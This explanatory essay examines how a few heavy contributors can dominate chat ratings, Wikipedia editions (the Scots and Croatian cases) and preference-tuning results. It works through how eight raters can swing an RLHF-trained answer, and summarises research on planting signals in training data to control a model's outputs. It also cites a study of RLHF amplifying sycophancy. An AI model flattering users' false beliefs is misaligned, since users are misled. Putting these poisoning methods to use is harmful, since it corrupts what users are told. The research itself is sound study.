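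*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. The study used rated chats to follow trends over time because Anthropic kept them longer than unrated ones. On a rare subject, a few people's rated chats could therefore accumulate while other people's unrated chats expire.

When so few people rate, one habitual rater can supply most of the ratings. Suppose that in one year 500 people each have four conversations about darkroom timers and rate 2% of them, as the Google developers did. That makes 2,000 conversations, 40 of them rated. One restorer has another 100 conversations and rates them all. The restorer supplies less than 5% of the conversations but 71% of the rated ones (100 of 140). Such users may exist, since 23 people in the ChatGPT survey said they gave a rating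 every time they used it.

An AI company that learns from users' follow-up messages gets feedback from more people than one that relies on thumbs ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or annoyance in software developers' follow-up messages. The model found one or the other in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating, and most of this feedback was negative. Its labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases they checked. This method would reduce the influence of people who only click ratings often, but not of people who keep writing corrections.

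### Whether rarer topics are more concentrated

Chat and feedback data on niche topics should be concentrated because few people contribute. If *n* people contribute on a topic, the five most active must supply at least 5/*n* of the material, which is their share when everyone contributes equally. Aya had a median of 15 contributors per language, which puts the minimum at a third. English had 130, which puts it at only 4%. If some contributors are much more active than others, the top five's share on a small topic can easily approach 100%.

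Aya comes closest to testing this, with languages in place of topics, and its results are mixed. Zulu and Sindhi fit the expectation. But Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, had 14,597 entries, more than any other language in the dataset, and was among the least concentrated. English had far more contributors but fewer entries. Singh and colleagues found no direct relationship between a language's number of contributors and its number of entries. Few websites are in Malagasy, yet enough of its speakers contributed to spread the entries across many people. How well a project recruits seems to affect concentration at least as much as how rare the language is. Languages are also an imperfect substitute for topics, because a Zulu speaker can write about anything.

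Common topics can be concentrated too. Fiction made up a third of WildChat's English conversations, but 2% of its users dominated it. And a rare topic can have many contributors. Thousands of people might each ask once about an unusual side effect of a medicine, and such one-off visits are common in WildChat. The number of conversations alone can't distinguish such a topic from one that only a few enthusiasts discuss.

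Donated chat histories offer weak evidence that a few people can shift a topic's share of conversations. Among the Pakistani donors, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 21% of men's. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella repeatedly resampled the donors, keeping each person's history whole, they could no longer rule out a difference of zero. Only 50 of these donors were women, so a few heavy users could have produced much of the gap, but so could ordinary variation in such a small group.

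A proper test would sort a large collection of chats into narrow topics, then count each topic's contributors and the share of its chats that came from the top five. It would also need a baseline for how concentrated a topic would be by chance when it has few chats. Researchers could get one by randomly shuffling users among the conversations while keeping each user's total and each topic's total the same. If rare topics were more concentrated in the real data than in the shuffled data, small numbers alone couldn't explain the difference. Nobody seems to have published such a test. WildChat could support a rough version, and Gupta and colleagues and Hicke and Tomlinson have released their labels for it, but those labels are too broad to use directly. Hicke and Tomlinson used only thirty subject areas, so any chats about darkroom timers would be grouped with many other topics.

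Companies could run the test on far better data, since they can link chats to accounts. But privacy rules may prevent them from publishing the most relevant results. Hicke and Tomlinson reported every Copilot figure as an aggregate over more than 200 users. Under that rule, nobody could publish a figure for a topic with eight contributors.

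## What Wikipedia shows about small groups of editors

Outsiders can't see who wrote the chats a developer trains on, but Wikipedia keeps every version of every article and records which account or internet address made each change, so researchers have been measuring its contributors for two decades. Volunteers also write most of the site's rules and choose its administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors. In a few of the smaller language editions, one person or a small group has written much of the text or taken control of the rules.

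### How much the most active editors write

The best-known figure comes from Sorin Matei and Brian Britt, who analysed about 250 million edits from Wikipedia's first ten years, 2001 to 2010. The top 1% of editors had produced 77% of the content, according to Vice's *Nearly All of Wikipedia Is Written By Just 1 Percent* (2017), or about 80%, according to Purdue University's *Wikipedia's 1%* (2017).

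"Content" here means effort, measured in characters. Matei, Abu Jabal and Bertino (2018), in *Social-collaborative determinants of content quality in online knowledge production systems*, give the formula for a modified version of the method. For each edit, they count the characters that the editor added (*A*), deleted (*D*) and modified (*M*), then calculate

contribution = max(*A*, *D*) − 0.5 × min(*A*, *D*) + *M*

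If an editor replaces a 200-character paragraph with a new one of 500 characters, and *M* is zero, the edit scores 500 − 100 = 400. Deletions also earn credit, so a vandal who wipes a 10,000-character article scores 10,000, and so does the person who restores it. The scores therefore measure how much people changed, which can be very different from how much of the current text they wrote.

With data up to August 2016, the top 1%'s share was 87%. Matei and his co-authors attribute the rise to the extra years, but they had also changed the method, which may account for some of it. A different method can change the result that much. Matei and Bruno (2015), in *Pareto's 80/20 law and social differentiation*, weighted additions, deletions and changes differently and found that 1% of contributors had generated only 40% of the content over roughly the same decade that Matei and Britt studied.

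One percent of editors can also be a large group. Vice took 1% of the 132,000 editors active in a single month and concluded that about 1,300 people were writing most of the encyclopedia. But Matei and Bruno counted 21 million contributors over the decade, and 1% of those is 210,000 people. Matei told Vice that about 40% of the leading group dropped out every five weeks. These figures cover all of Wikipedia, so they don't show how many people edit any one subject, which could be two or three people or thousands.

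In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) measured editors' contributions by how often people viewed their words. Each time someone opens an article, editors get one "persistent word view" for every word of theirs that is still in it, excluding very common words. If a hobbyist adds 20 words to an article on darkroom timers and 50 people open it before the words are deleted, the hobbyist gets 1,000 persistent word views. When someone undoes vandalism, credit for the restored words goes back to whoever wrote them.

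The researchers applied this measure to 58 million edits made by 4.2 million editors up to October 2006. Logs of past page views no longer existed, so the researchers estimated the views from a month of server logs in 2007, assuming that articles' relative popularity had stayed fairly stable. The 10% of editors who made the most edits accounted for 86% of word views, and the top 0.1%, about 4,200 people, accounted for 44%. About a quarter of all word views went to text by anonymous editors, whom the researchers left out of some analyses because an internet address doesn't reliably identify an editor. If these percentages also exclude anonymous editors, the top 0.1% accounted for about a third of all word views.

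Word views give the most weight to popular articles. Pretraining uses an article's text however many people have read it, although a developer may choose to repeat sources it trusts. To judge who shapes a model's training text, it would be more useful to know who wrote the words still on the page than how often people view them.

### What occasional editors add

In 2006, the programmer and writer Aaron Swartz tried to find out who writes Wikipedia. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, had said that the most active 2% of users, about 1,400 people, made 73.4% of the edits. According to *a new look at who writes wikipedia* (2006), Swartz picked some articles at random and measured how much of each edit remained in the latest version. *Who Writes Wikipedia* (2006) quotes his conclusion that outsiders "provide nearly all of the content". By his account, an outsider typically adds a block of information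 in one edit and insiders then make several edits to tidy it up, which is why insiders make most of the edits.

A blog post from the same week, *Aaron Swartz* (2006), objected that counting letters credits people for text they only restored after a vandal blanked the page. The flaw is real but doesn't necessarily weaken Swartz's conclusion. If regular editors do most of the restoring, he gave them too much credit, and outsiders wrote even more of the text than he thought.

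*Who Writes Wikipedia?* (Chhabra and Iyengar, 2020) tested the idea on the full histories of the 100 most-edited articles, almost two million versions. The researchers ranked each article's editors by number of edits. The bottom 90% had made only a few edits each, while the top 1% had made at least 32 on average. The researchers then traced who had first added each word, proper noun, reference, image and link to another article. The bottom 90% had contributed more than the top 1% in every category except images. They had also contributed more of the words that survived to the final version.

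In the article on George W. Bush, the bottom 90% of editors made 82% of the edits that a machine-learning scoring service classified as damaging. They also made a third of the edits it classified as good-faith, nearly as many as the top 1% made. Of the top 1%'s edits, 29% only changed formatting and 26% only removed material, compared with 22% and 11% for the least active half of editors.

Chhabra and Iyengar ranked people separately within each article, though. Someone with 50,000 edits across Wikipedia but only one to the Bush article counts as an occasional editor of that article. Some of the substance they credit to the bottom 90% must therefore have come from experienced Wikipedians. This could explain part of the disagreement with Priedhorsky and colleagues, who ranked people by their edits across the whole site.

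The figures on removal matter for niche topics because an editor can determine what an article says without writing much of it. Suppose a passing clockmaker adds a well-sourced paragraph recommending light oil for darkroom timers, and one of the eight restorers deletes it. The clockmaker wrote all the new material, but readers still see only the advice to use graphite grease. On a heavily edited article, someone would probably object, since each of Chhabra and Iyengar's 100 articles had more than 3,200 contributors.

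Most pages have far fewer editors than that. In the data that Matei and colleagues used, the median page had two versions and two registered editors. They counted about 39 million pages when English Wikipedia had only about five million articles, so most of the pages were probably redirects and other minor pages. The median for real articles must be higher, but an article on an obscure device may well have only a few editors who know the subject.

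### Recent counts

Editing on Wikipedia has not become more equal since those early studies. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) tracked the English edition from 2001 to July 2025, excluding anonymous edits and the automated accounts they could identify. They calculated the Gini coefficient of edits each month, which is 0 if everyone makes the same number and approaches 1 if one person makes them all. For articles, it has stayed at about 0.8 since 2005. The share of monthly edits made by the top 1% of editors has grown on articles and on three of the four kinds of discussion and policy page they studied. Swartz's objection to Wales also applies to these figures, because they count edits.

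The number of people who discuss Wikipedia's rules has shrunk especially fast. At its peak, about 7% of active editors joined these discussions each month, but by June 2025 only 0.8% did. Reeves and colleagues worry mainly that the remaining volunteers will burn out or leave. A small group could also more easily change rules that few other people are watching.

Fewer newcomers are arriving to replace them. New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while total edits rose by 37%, according to *Wikipedia at 25* by Henner (2026), a former board chair of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. Henner also reports that "edits per new user" have more than doubled. This seems to be total edits divided by new registrations (1.37 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 2.1), so it doesn't mean that each newcomer edits twice as much.

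These counts cover whole editions, whereas *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) looks at four subjects (conspiracy theories, controversies, cooking and science) in over 150 language editions. In each subject, a small group made most of the edits. Other people undid very active editors' work less often than occasional editors' work in cooking and science, but more often in conspiracy theories and controversies, so heavy contributors to those two subjects seem to meet resistance. All four subjects are far broader than darkroom timers, where there may be no other editors to challenge a heavy contributor.

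It isn't bad in itself for a small group of editors to do most of the work on an encyclopedia. Matei and colleagues found that Wikipedia's average quality rose as the work became more concentrated, perhaps because stable groups develop better habits. But their quality scores came from a program that measures features such as an article's length, references, headings and links. It doesn't check whether the article is true, or even whether it is in the right language.

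### Scots Wikipedia

In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that much of the Scots edition of Wikipedia wasn't in Scots, a close relative of English with its own vocabulary and grammar. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written tens of thousands of the edition's articles, between a third and a half of them. Many consisted of English sentences with some words replaced by Scots ones from a dictionary and others respelled to look Scottish. The teenager had started at 12, had become an administrator, and appeared to be trying to help.

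This closely resembles the case of the eight restorers when they are sincere and wrong. One power user supplied a large share of the material on a subject where little else existed, at least in that encyclopedia. No rule prevented Scots speakers from correcting the articles, and some had complained, but too few were editing to keep up with one prolific volunteer. A reader who didn't know Scots couldn't tell that the articles were wrong, and might reasonably have assumed that Scots speakers had written them.

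Wikipedia repairs obvious damage quickly, which can make it seem better at handling this kind of error than it is. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that editors repaired 42% of damage before more than about one person could have seen it, but 11% of incidents lasted for more than 100 views. In one, someone replaced the introduction to an article about the actor Daniel Baldwin with nonsense. The next day another editor removed the nonsense but forgot to restore the introduction, which stayed missing for three months. The researchers could identify damage only when a later editor reversed it, usually with a comment about vandalism, so they would have counted an error that nobody recognised, such as a page of invented Scots, as undamaged text.

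Once someone did look, the problem was easy to trace because the article histories were public. Anyone could see that the same account name kept appearing and count its contributions. Scots speakers then organised to correct or delete the pages.

### Croatian Wikipedia

In the Croatian edition, by contrast, many people noticed what was wrong but couldn't fix it. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the edition from about 2011 to 2020 and gave it a far-right slant. The best-known example is its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor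 camp" and gave Holocaust deniers' estimates of the death toll as much weight as historians'.

In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment that called this "project capture", meaning that an organised group had taken control of a self-governed site's content and rules. Kharazian and colleagues used 15 interviews with editors, administrators and people who work across many editions to reconstruct how it happened.

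The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. According to a founder of the Serbian edition, the new group's leader was for a time "practically the only active bureaucrat" (a user who can appoint administrators) on the Croatian one, so joining the leadership depended on knowing him and his friends. Another prominent administrator set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting them on the site.

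The group also put allies in positions meant to restrain it. Wikipedia gives a few trusted users, called checkusers, access to technical data such as internet addresses so they can catch people who use several accounts. The administrator with the private channels installed two friendly checkusers, and one of them later fabricated data to try to clear himself, according to an interviewee who investigates misconduct across editions. Members of the group also used false accounts to rig elections for administrators.

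With those powers, they could delete text they disliked and block the people who wrote it. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. Administrators also deleted an editor's additions on LGBT topics over points of grammar or style. Many editors gave up, which left even fewer people to object. By 2020, volunteers had gotten many of the administrators removed, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. The administrators who replaced them still spend much of their time keeping vandalism out.

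### Why the neighbouring editions escaped

Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are standard forms of a language that their speakers share, and each has its own Wikipedia. An older Serbo-Croatian edition serves everyone. The Foundation's assessment partly blamed the decision to create separate national editions, but that doesn't explain why the Serbian and Bosnian ones avoided the same fate. Kharazian and colleagues give these figures, with monthly averages since 2016:

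| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices used to read it per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |

The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions had the fewest editors but were not taken over, so a shortage of editors is not enough to explain a takeover. Kharazian and colleagues argue that these two editions weren't worth taking over. Both had smaller audiences, and search engines rarely showed the Serbo-Croatian edition to people looking for a national one. Contributors to the Serbo-Croatian edition also tended to be people who had tired of nationalist arguments elsewhere, and one Serbian editor described it as a place for "outcasts".

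The Serbian edition was as tempting a target as the Croatian one, with as many readers and equally strong national feeling, but it chose and restrained its leaders differently. One of its founders made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This brought in people with different politics before any faction could shut the others out, though an attacker could have qualified too. One editor recalled an even split between liberals and right-wingers, with each side able to step in when the other went too far.

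The Serbian edition also wrote down what administrators could do and how to remove them. Only people who had edited recently and had an account for at least three months could vote on administrators, which made it harder to win a vote with new fake accounts. As late as June 2021, the Croatian edition's page on administrators listed no procedure for removing one, and its rules on blocking were still a proposal in October 2022. Serbia also had an active local Wikimedia organisation whose outreach and public events brought outside attention to the project.

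The explanation fits the four cases well, but Kharazian and colleagues built it from those same cases. They interviewed people in English, which none of the editions uses, and two former Croatian administrators who allegedly played central roles never replied. The capture may also have caused some of the difference in editor numbers, since the averages start in 2016, after the group had spent years driving people away.

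Croatian Wikipedia may not be the only case. Editors have made similar complaints about the Azerbaijani edition. They described abusive blocks, false accounts and decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and linked these to distorted articles about the Armenian genocide. Kharazian and colleagues mention public reports of comparable problems in the Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions. On Chinese Wikipedia, the Foundation banned several administrators in 2021 over what it called "infiltration concerns". Government pressure may have played a part, which would make it a different kind of takeover.

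### Small editions as training data

Errors like these can reach language models because developers train them on Wikipedia, including its small editions. In 2018 Google released a multilingual version of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Google trained it on roughly the hundred largest Wikipedias, including the Scots, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions. The training data therefore included the Scots edition as it stood two years before the Reddit post, and the Croatian edition while the group was in charge.

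The text's presence in the training data doesn't show how it affected the models. The two editions should pose different risks. Jasenovac has an article in many languages, and a multilingual model can carry facts from one language to another, so accurate accounts can offset the distorted one. There is much less to offset the bad Scots, because a model can't learn to write Scots from English or German articles, and the web has little other Scots text. If a model writes odd Scots today, the teenager's articles are an obvious possible cause, but a model trained on little Scots might produce the same mixture of English grammar and Scottish spelling without them. A researcher could test this by training the same model with and without those articles and asking Scots speakers to judge the results.

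Several much larger languages also have small Wikipedias. Henner reports 160,000 articles in Hindi, which has 600 million speakers, and 80,000 in Swahili, which has 100 million. For the smallest languages, Wikipedia can be one of the few large text collections that a developer can easily obtain.

Translation software can make the problem worse. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of it, and contributors later began pasting in machine translations. A translation program trained on little Greenlandic makes mistakes, contributors publish them as articles, and later programs may be trained on those articles, so errors can build up without anyone intending harm. In 2025 Wehr asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed.

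These routes all depend on pretraining on public text. They show how a few people can come to dominate a source that developers use, but not that ratings or private chats have the same effect. Experiments are needed to find out how many such documents it takes to change a model's answers.

### Editing a page and rating an answer

The eight restorers could try to influence an encyclopedia article or a chatbot's training, and people who disagree would face very different obstacles in each case.

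On Wikipedia, an opponent can see what a small group of editors did. The article's history shows who replaced "oil" with "grease" and when, and its talk page may show why. The opponent can reverse the change, ask for a source or bring in other editors. Henner argues that this process is more valuable than the articles, because anyone can trace a claim to its origin. Outsiders can't inspect or reverse a chatbot's training on chats in the same way. A clockmaker who hears "graphite grease" from a chatbot can't find out whether eight people taught it that. The clockmaker can correct the chatbot, but can't tell whether the correction will enter the training data or how many others it will compete with.

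Public records don't guarantee a remedy. The Croatian editors could see every abusive block and deletion, but they complained in public for years before anyone removed the administrators. Still, their complaints and the page histories gave journalists, other Wikipedians and eventually the Foundation evidence to examine. If eight people had distorted a chatbot's answers in the same way, only its developer could have investigated.

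Ordinary chat users, however, can't capture a model the way the administrators captured Croatian Wikipedia, because they lack the powers that made that takeover possible. They can propose or approve a sentence, but they can't publish it in the model's answers, and the developer's training may give it little weight or ignore it. They also can't block the clockmaker, delete other people's ratings, appoint friends to check for false accounts or rewrite the rules. Someone who prefers oil can keep saying so, however active the group is.

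A small community might still do what the teenager did to Scots Wikipedia. That mostly took persistence and a lack of competition, since few Scots speakers were editing there. Figures from WildChat and the Aya project suggest that contributions to chat and feedback data can be just as lopsided, at least in some collections.

A developer has more authority over its model than the Wikimedia Foundation normally exercises over an edition's articles. Without a vote, it can discard a user's chats, limit how many it uses from each account, or retrain the model. It may also hold account data similar to what checkusers rely on. But that authority helps only if someone at the company realises that an answer is wrong. On Wikipedia, a reader who spoke Scots could point out the errors and show others the evidence. A developer that receives one complaint about spring lubricant, and hundreds of chats that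 favour grease, may conclude that the complaint is wrong.

Wikipedia also requires published sources, so editors can't add their own unpublished findings. If the restorers have learned from opening hundreds of timers that oil ruins the springs, they can't put that in an article until a reliable publication has printed it, but they can tell a chatbot the same day. A model could therefore gain knowledge from chats that Wikipedia's rules would exclude, but it could just as easily pick up a mistake that a request for a source would have stopped.

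When an editor fixes an article, the next reader sees the new version, but a model trained on the old version keeps what it learned until the developer trains it again. Old copies of the article can also remain in datasets that developers reuse. Scots speakers could repair the Scots Wikipedia, but they couldn't remove the earlier text from copies that people had already downloaded.

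## When a small share of the data decides the answer

Whether eight people can decide an answer through preference tuning depends on how many other ratings bear on the same question. Suppose a developer has ten million rated chats, of which 1,000 are about what to put on a darkroom timer's mainspring. The eight restorers rated 600 of these, 75 each, and 400 other people rated one each. In each chat, the user chose between an answer recommending graphite grease and one recommending light oil. The restorers always chose grease, and the others always chose oil. The restorers therefore supplied 0.006% of all the ratings but 60% of those on this topic.

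### From 60% of the ratings to 98% of the answers

The developer first turns these choices into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. To fit a topic on which A won 60% of the comparisons, the reward model needs a gap of

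*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The formula treats the 1,000 choices as if one indecisive person had made them all, choosing grease 60% of the time. Nobody in the example is indecisive, and the reward model has no record that only eight people made 600 of the choices.

The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores, but with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective in a form equivalent to

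maximise: average reward − *τ* × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *τ* is the strength of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use *β* for 1/*τ*, so a strength of 0.1 is a *β* of 10 in their notation.) The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*r*/*τ*), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With two answers, this means

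odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*τ*)

If the starting model was equally likely to recommend grease or oil and *τ* is 0.1, the odds of recommending grease become e^4.05, or about 58 to 1. A newcomer who asks about the spring would be told to use grease 98% of the time.

The new odds can be calculated more quickly as 1.5 raised to the power 1/*τ*, here 1.5¹⁰, because the gap is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. The table gives the probability of grease for other values, still starting from even odds.

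| Share of the topic's ratings that favour grease | *τ* = 1 | *τ* = 0.5 | *τ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

When the penalty has a strength of 1, the model's answers split in the same proportions as the ratings. With a weaker penalty, the model almost always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is modest. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model but has the same solution in this idealised case, because its formula comes from the same objective.

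If the developer uses at most five chats from each person, the eight have 40 of the remaining 440 ratings, the gap becomes ln(40/400) ≈ −2.3, and the chance that the model recommends grease falls to one in ten billion. The exact cap matters, because with a cap of 49 the eight would have 392 ratings against 400, and the model would still recommend grease 45% of the time.

### What the example assumes

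The cap works so well in the example because the 400 people all know to use oil. Real newcomers mostly ask about a timer because they don't know the answer. If the 400 chose at random, 200 for each answer, grease would have 800 of the 1,000 ratings. A cap of five ratings per person would leave 240 for grease and 200 for oil, and the model would still recommend grease 86% of the time. So a few people with a firm opinion can decide the answer despite a strict cap if everyone else is guessing, which is a good result if those few are right.

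The eight also have to agree with one another. If they chose oil in a fifth of their chats, grease would have 480 ratings to oil's 520, and the model would recommend grease only 31% of the time. Grease loses its majority once fewer than five in six of their ratings favour it.

The example also relies on an idealised case analysed by Shapira and colleagues, in which the reward model has unlimited data and can give any answer any score, and the language model reaches the exact optimum. Real training falls short of these conditions. The example also assumes that the timer ratings affect only timer questions, that no other reward signal applies, and that each rating compares the two lubricants. In practice, a user may choose between two answers that both recommend oil, and that choice doesn't count for either lubricant.

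### Why training enlarges a majority

The jump from 60% to 98% is an instance of a more general result. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour that can be measured in an answer, training changes its frequency by

Cov(behaviour, e^(*r*/*τ*)) / average of e^(*r*/*τ*)

The covariance and the average weight are both calculated over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to have larger weights e^(*r*/*τ*) than answers without it. Here the behaviour is recommending grease. Grease answers have a weight of 57.7 and oil answers a weight of 1, so the average weight is 29.3 and the covariance is 14.2. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives 0.48, so the share of answers recommending grease rises by 48 percentage points, from 50% to 98%.

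Training harder only enlarges a bias the reward already has. The eight's small majority on the topic therefore matters more than the developer's choice of *τ*, which can't make oil the favoured answer while grease scores higher.

Real answers complicate this, because two answers that both recommend oil can get very different scores. When the penalty is strong, the comparison depends on the average score of each kind of answer, but as the penalty weakens, it depends more on the few highest scores. A few exceptionally well-written oil answers could then win even if grease answers scored higher on average.

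Shapira and colleagues developed this theory to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreeing answers scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but the method only selects among answers and does not change the model's weights.

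They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since people may favour an answer that repeats their own mistake. Chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts when they click thumbs-up, whereas a developer can give a paid annotator someone else's question. If the conjecture is right, the eight would favour answers that repeat their own belief more than outsiders rating the same answers would.

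### More than two answers

The eight need a majority of the topic's ratings when there are only two possible answers, but they may need less when there are three. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) shows that when a developer pools ratings from people who disagree, and the reward model has no data on who rated what, the resulting scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average success against all the others.

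If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry model's scores put the answers in the same order as their average win rates. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

Suppose some answers recommend leaving the spring dry, and the eight now supply only 40% of the ratings. They rank grease first, dry second and oil last, while everyone else ranks oil first, grease second and dry last.

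| Answer | Wins against grease | Wins against oil | Wins against dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grease | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Oil | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Dry | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these figures puts grease first, about 0.31 ahead of oil, even though 60% of the ratings rank oil above grease. With *τ* at 0.1 and the three answers equally likely before training, the trained model recommends grease about 95% of the time.

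With these rankings, the eight need just over a third of the ratings. If they rank oil below *k* poor alternatives like "leave it dry", they need only more than 1/(*k* + 2). They could sincerely rank the answers this way, believing that oil is the worst thing for a spring. But the result depends on everyone else ranking grease second, and on the developer collecting comparisons that include the poor answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which would leave the disagreement visible.

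### The collective action theorem

The worked example uses one set of numbers. A more general result comes from Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. They consider a company that trains a classifier, a program that assigns each input a label. Members of a group all make the same kind of change to their inputs, called planting a signal, and attach a label of the group's choosing. The group succeeds to the extent that the trained classifier gives that label to inputs carrying the signal. The researchers prove that

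success ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*)/*α*) × *Δ* × *ξ* − *ε*/(1 − *ε*)

Here *α* is the group's share of the data, and *ξ* is the share of everyone else's data that falls among the targeted inputs, so *ξ* is small when those inputs are rare. *Δ* measures the competition as the largest lead, across the targeted inputs, that the most common label in other people's data has over the group's label. *ε* measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one.

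To apply this to the timers, treat a question about the spring as the input and the preferred lubricant as the label. The theorem counts each person as one data point, so the eight have to enter as 600. Then *α* is 0.00006, *ξ* is about 0.00004, and *Δ* is 1 because everyone else prefers oil. With a perfect classifier, *ε* is zero. The guaranteed success is

1 − (0.99994/0.00006) × 1 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.33

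That is much lower than 98% because the theorem allows for the worst case. The 400 might all have asked questions that the eight also asked, which would cancel 400 of the eight's 600 chats and leave 200, or a third, unopposed. If everyone had asked the same question, a perfect classifier would choose grease every time.

The guarantee improves quickly as the competition weakens. If the other 400 favoured oil only 70 to 30, *Δ* would be 0.4 and the guarantee 73%. If there were only 40 of them, all preferring oil, it would be 93%. Hardt and colleagues also rearrange the bound to find what group size guarantees a given success rate. A share of about 0.04%, or some 4,000 chats, is enough for 90% success against the original 400. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions and the people they describe affect each other, uses a simpler version with *Δ* set to 1 and *ε* to zero,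 which guarantees at least 50% success to a group whose share is at least twice *ξ*.

If the eight control only the input, choosing what to ask while paid annotators judge the answers, the closest result is a second theorem, for people who can't change their labels. It replaces the middle term with ((1 − *p*)/(*p* × *α*)) × *ξ*, where *p* is the lowest probability that anyone's input already has the desired label. If annotators almost never favour grease, *p* is tiny, so this term becomes very large and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

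### Tests on résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a site for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to label each résumé with up to ten computing skills, and kept the rest for testing. In the simulated group's résumés, they inserted an unusual dash every 20 words and changed the label to a chosen skill. They then added the dash to every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted that skill.

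The group reliably controlled the prediction with well under 0.5% of the training data (fewer than 125 résumés). When members could add the dash but not change their labels, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1–5% of the whole dataset. Even then, they could get the skill onto the model's list but not consistently at the top. That became much easier after the researchers randomised some of the other labels, which fits the theory because random labels compete less strongly. Longer training also helped the group, but the spacing of the dashes made little difference.

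Nobody else uses the dash, so *ξ* is practically zero and this test resembles a topic on which the eight are the only contributors. One big difference is that the dash helps only people who know to add it. On a niche topic, the subject itself is the trigger, so a newcomer sets off the effect just by asking about timers. The other is that a classifier chooses from a fixed list while a chatbot composes its answer, so 125 résumés can't be converted into a number of chats.

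*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on a large model that suggests songs to add to a playlist. Putting one song into randomly chosen playlists in the training data made the model recommend it more, although changing a single playlist had little effect. The eight's influence would similarly come from repetition across many chats.

Organising such an effort is harder than the mathematics suggests, because people who don't take part may benefit anyway. Under a rule from Hardt and colleagues, a self-interested person joins only when the group's success exceeds *c*/(1 − *γ*), where *c* is the cost of taking part and *γ* is the fraction of the benefit that people who stay out still get. Everyone gets the same answer from a public chatbot, so *γ* is close to 1 and joining is rarely worthwhile. The eight avoid this problem because they chat about timers for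 their own reasons.

### Later versions of the theory

The original theorem applies to a classifier close to the best possible one, but training methods differ in how much weight they give each example. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, replace the group's share with an "effective size" that accounts for these weights. They found that methods meant to improve a model on minorities in its data made small groups more successful and large groups less so.

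A developer who tries to improve a model on rare subjects could increase the eight's influence. Giving every timer chat five times the weight would keep the ratio at 600 to 400. But some methods give extra weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong. If the earlier model recommended oil, only the eight's chats would count as mistakes, and at five times the weight they would count as 3,000 chats against 400.

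Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, ask what a group can know before it acts when its members see only their own data. In their version, the targeted inputs differ in how hard they are to influence, so success rises in steps as the group grows. The eight might get the answer they want to "what should I put on the spring?" well before they get the one they want to "can I use sewing-machine oil?"

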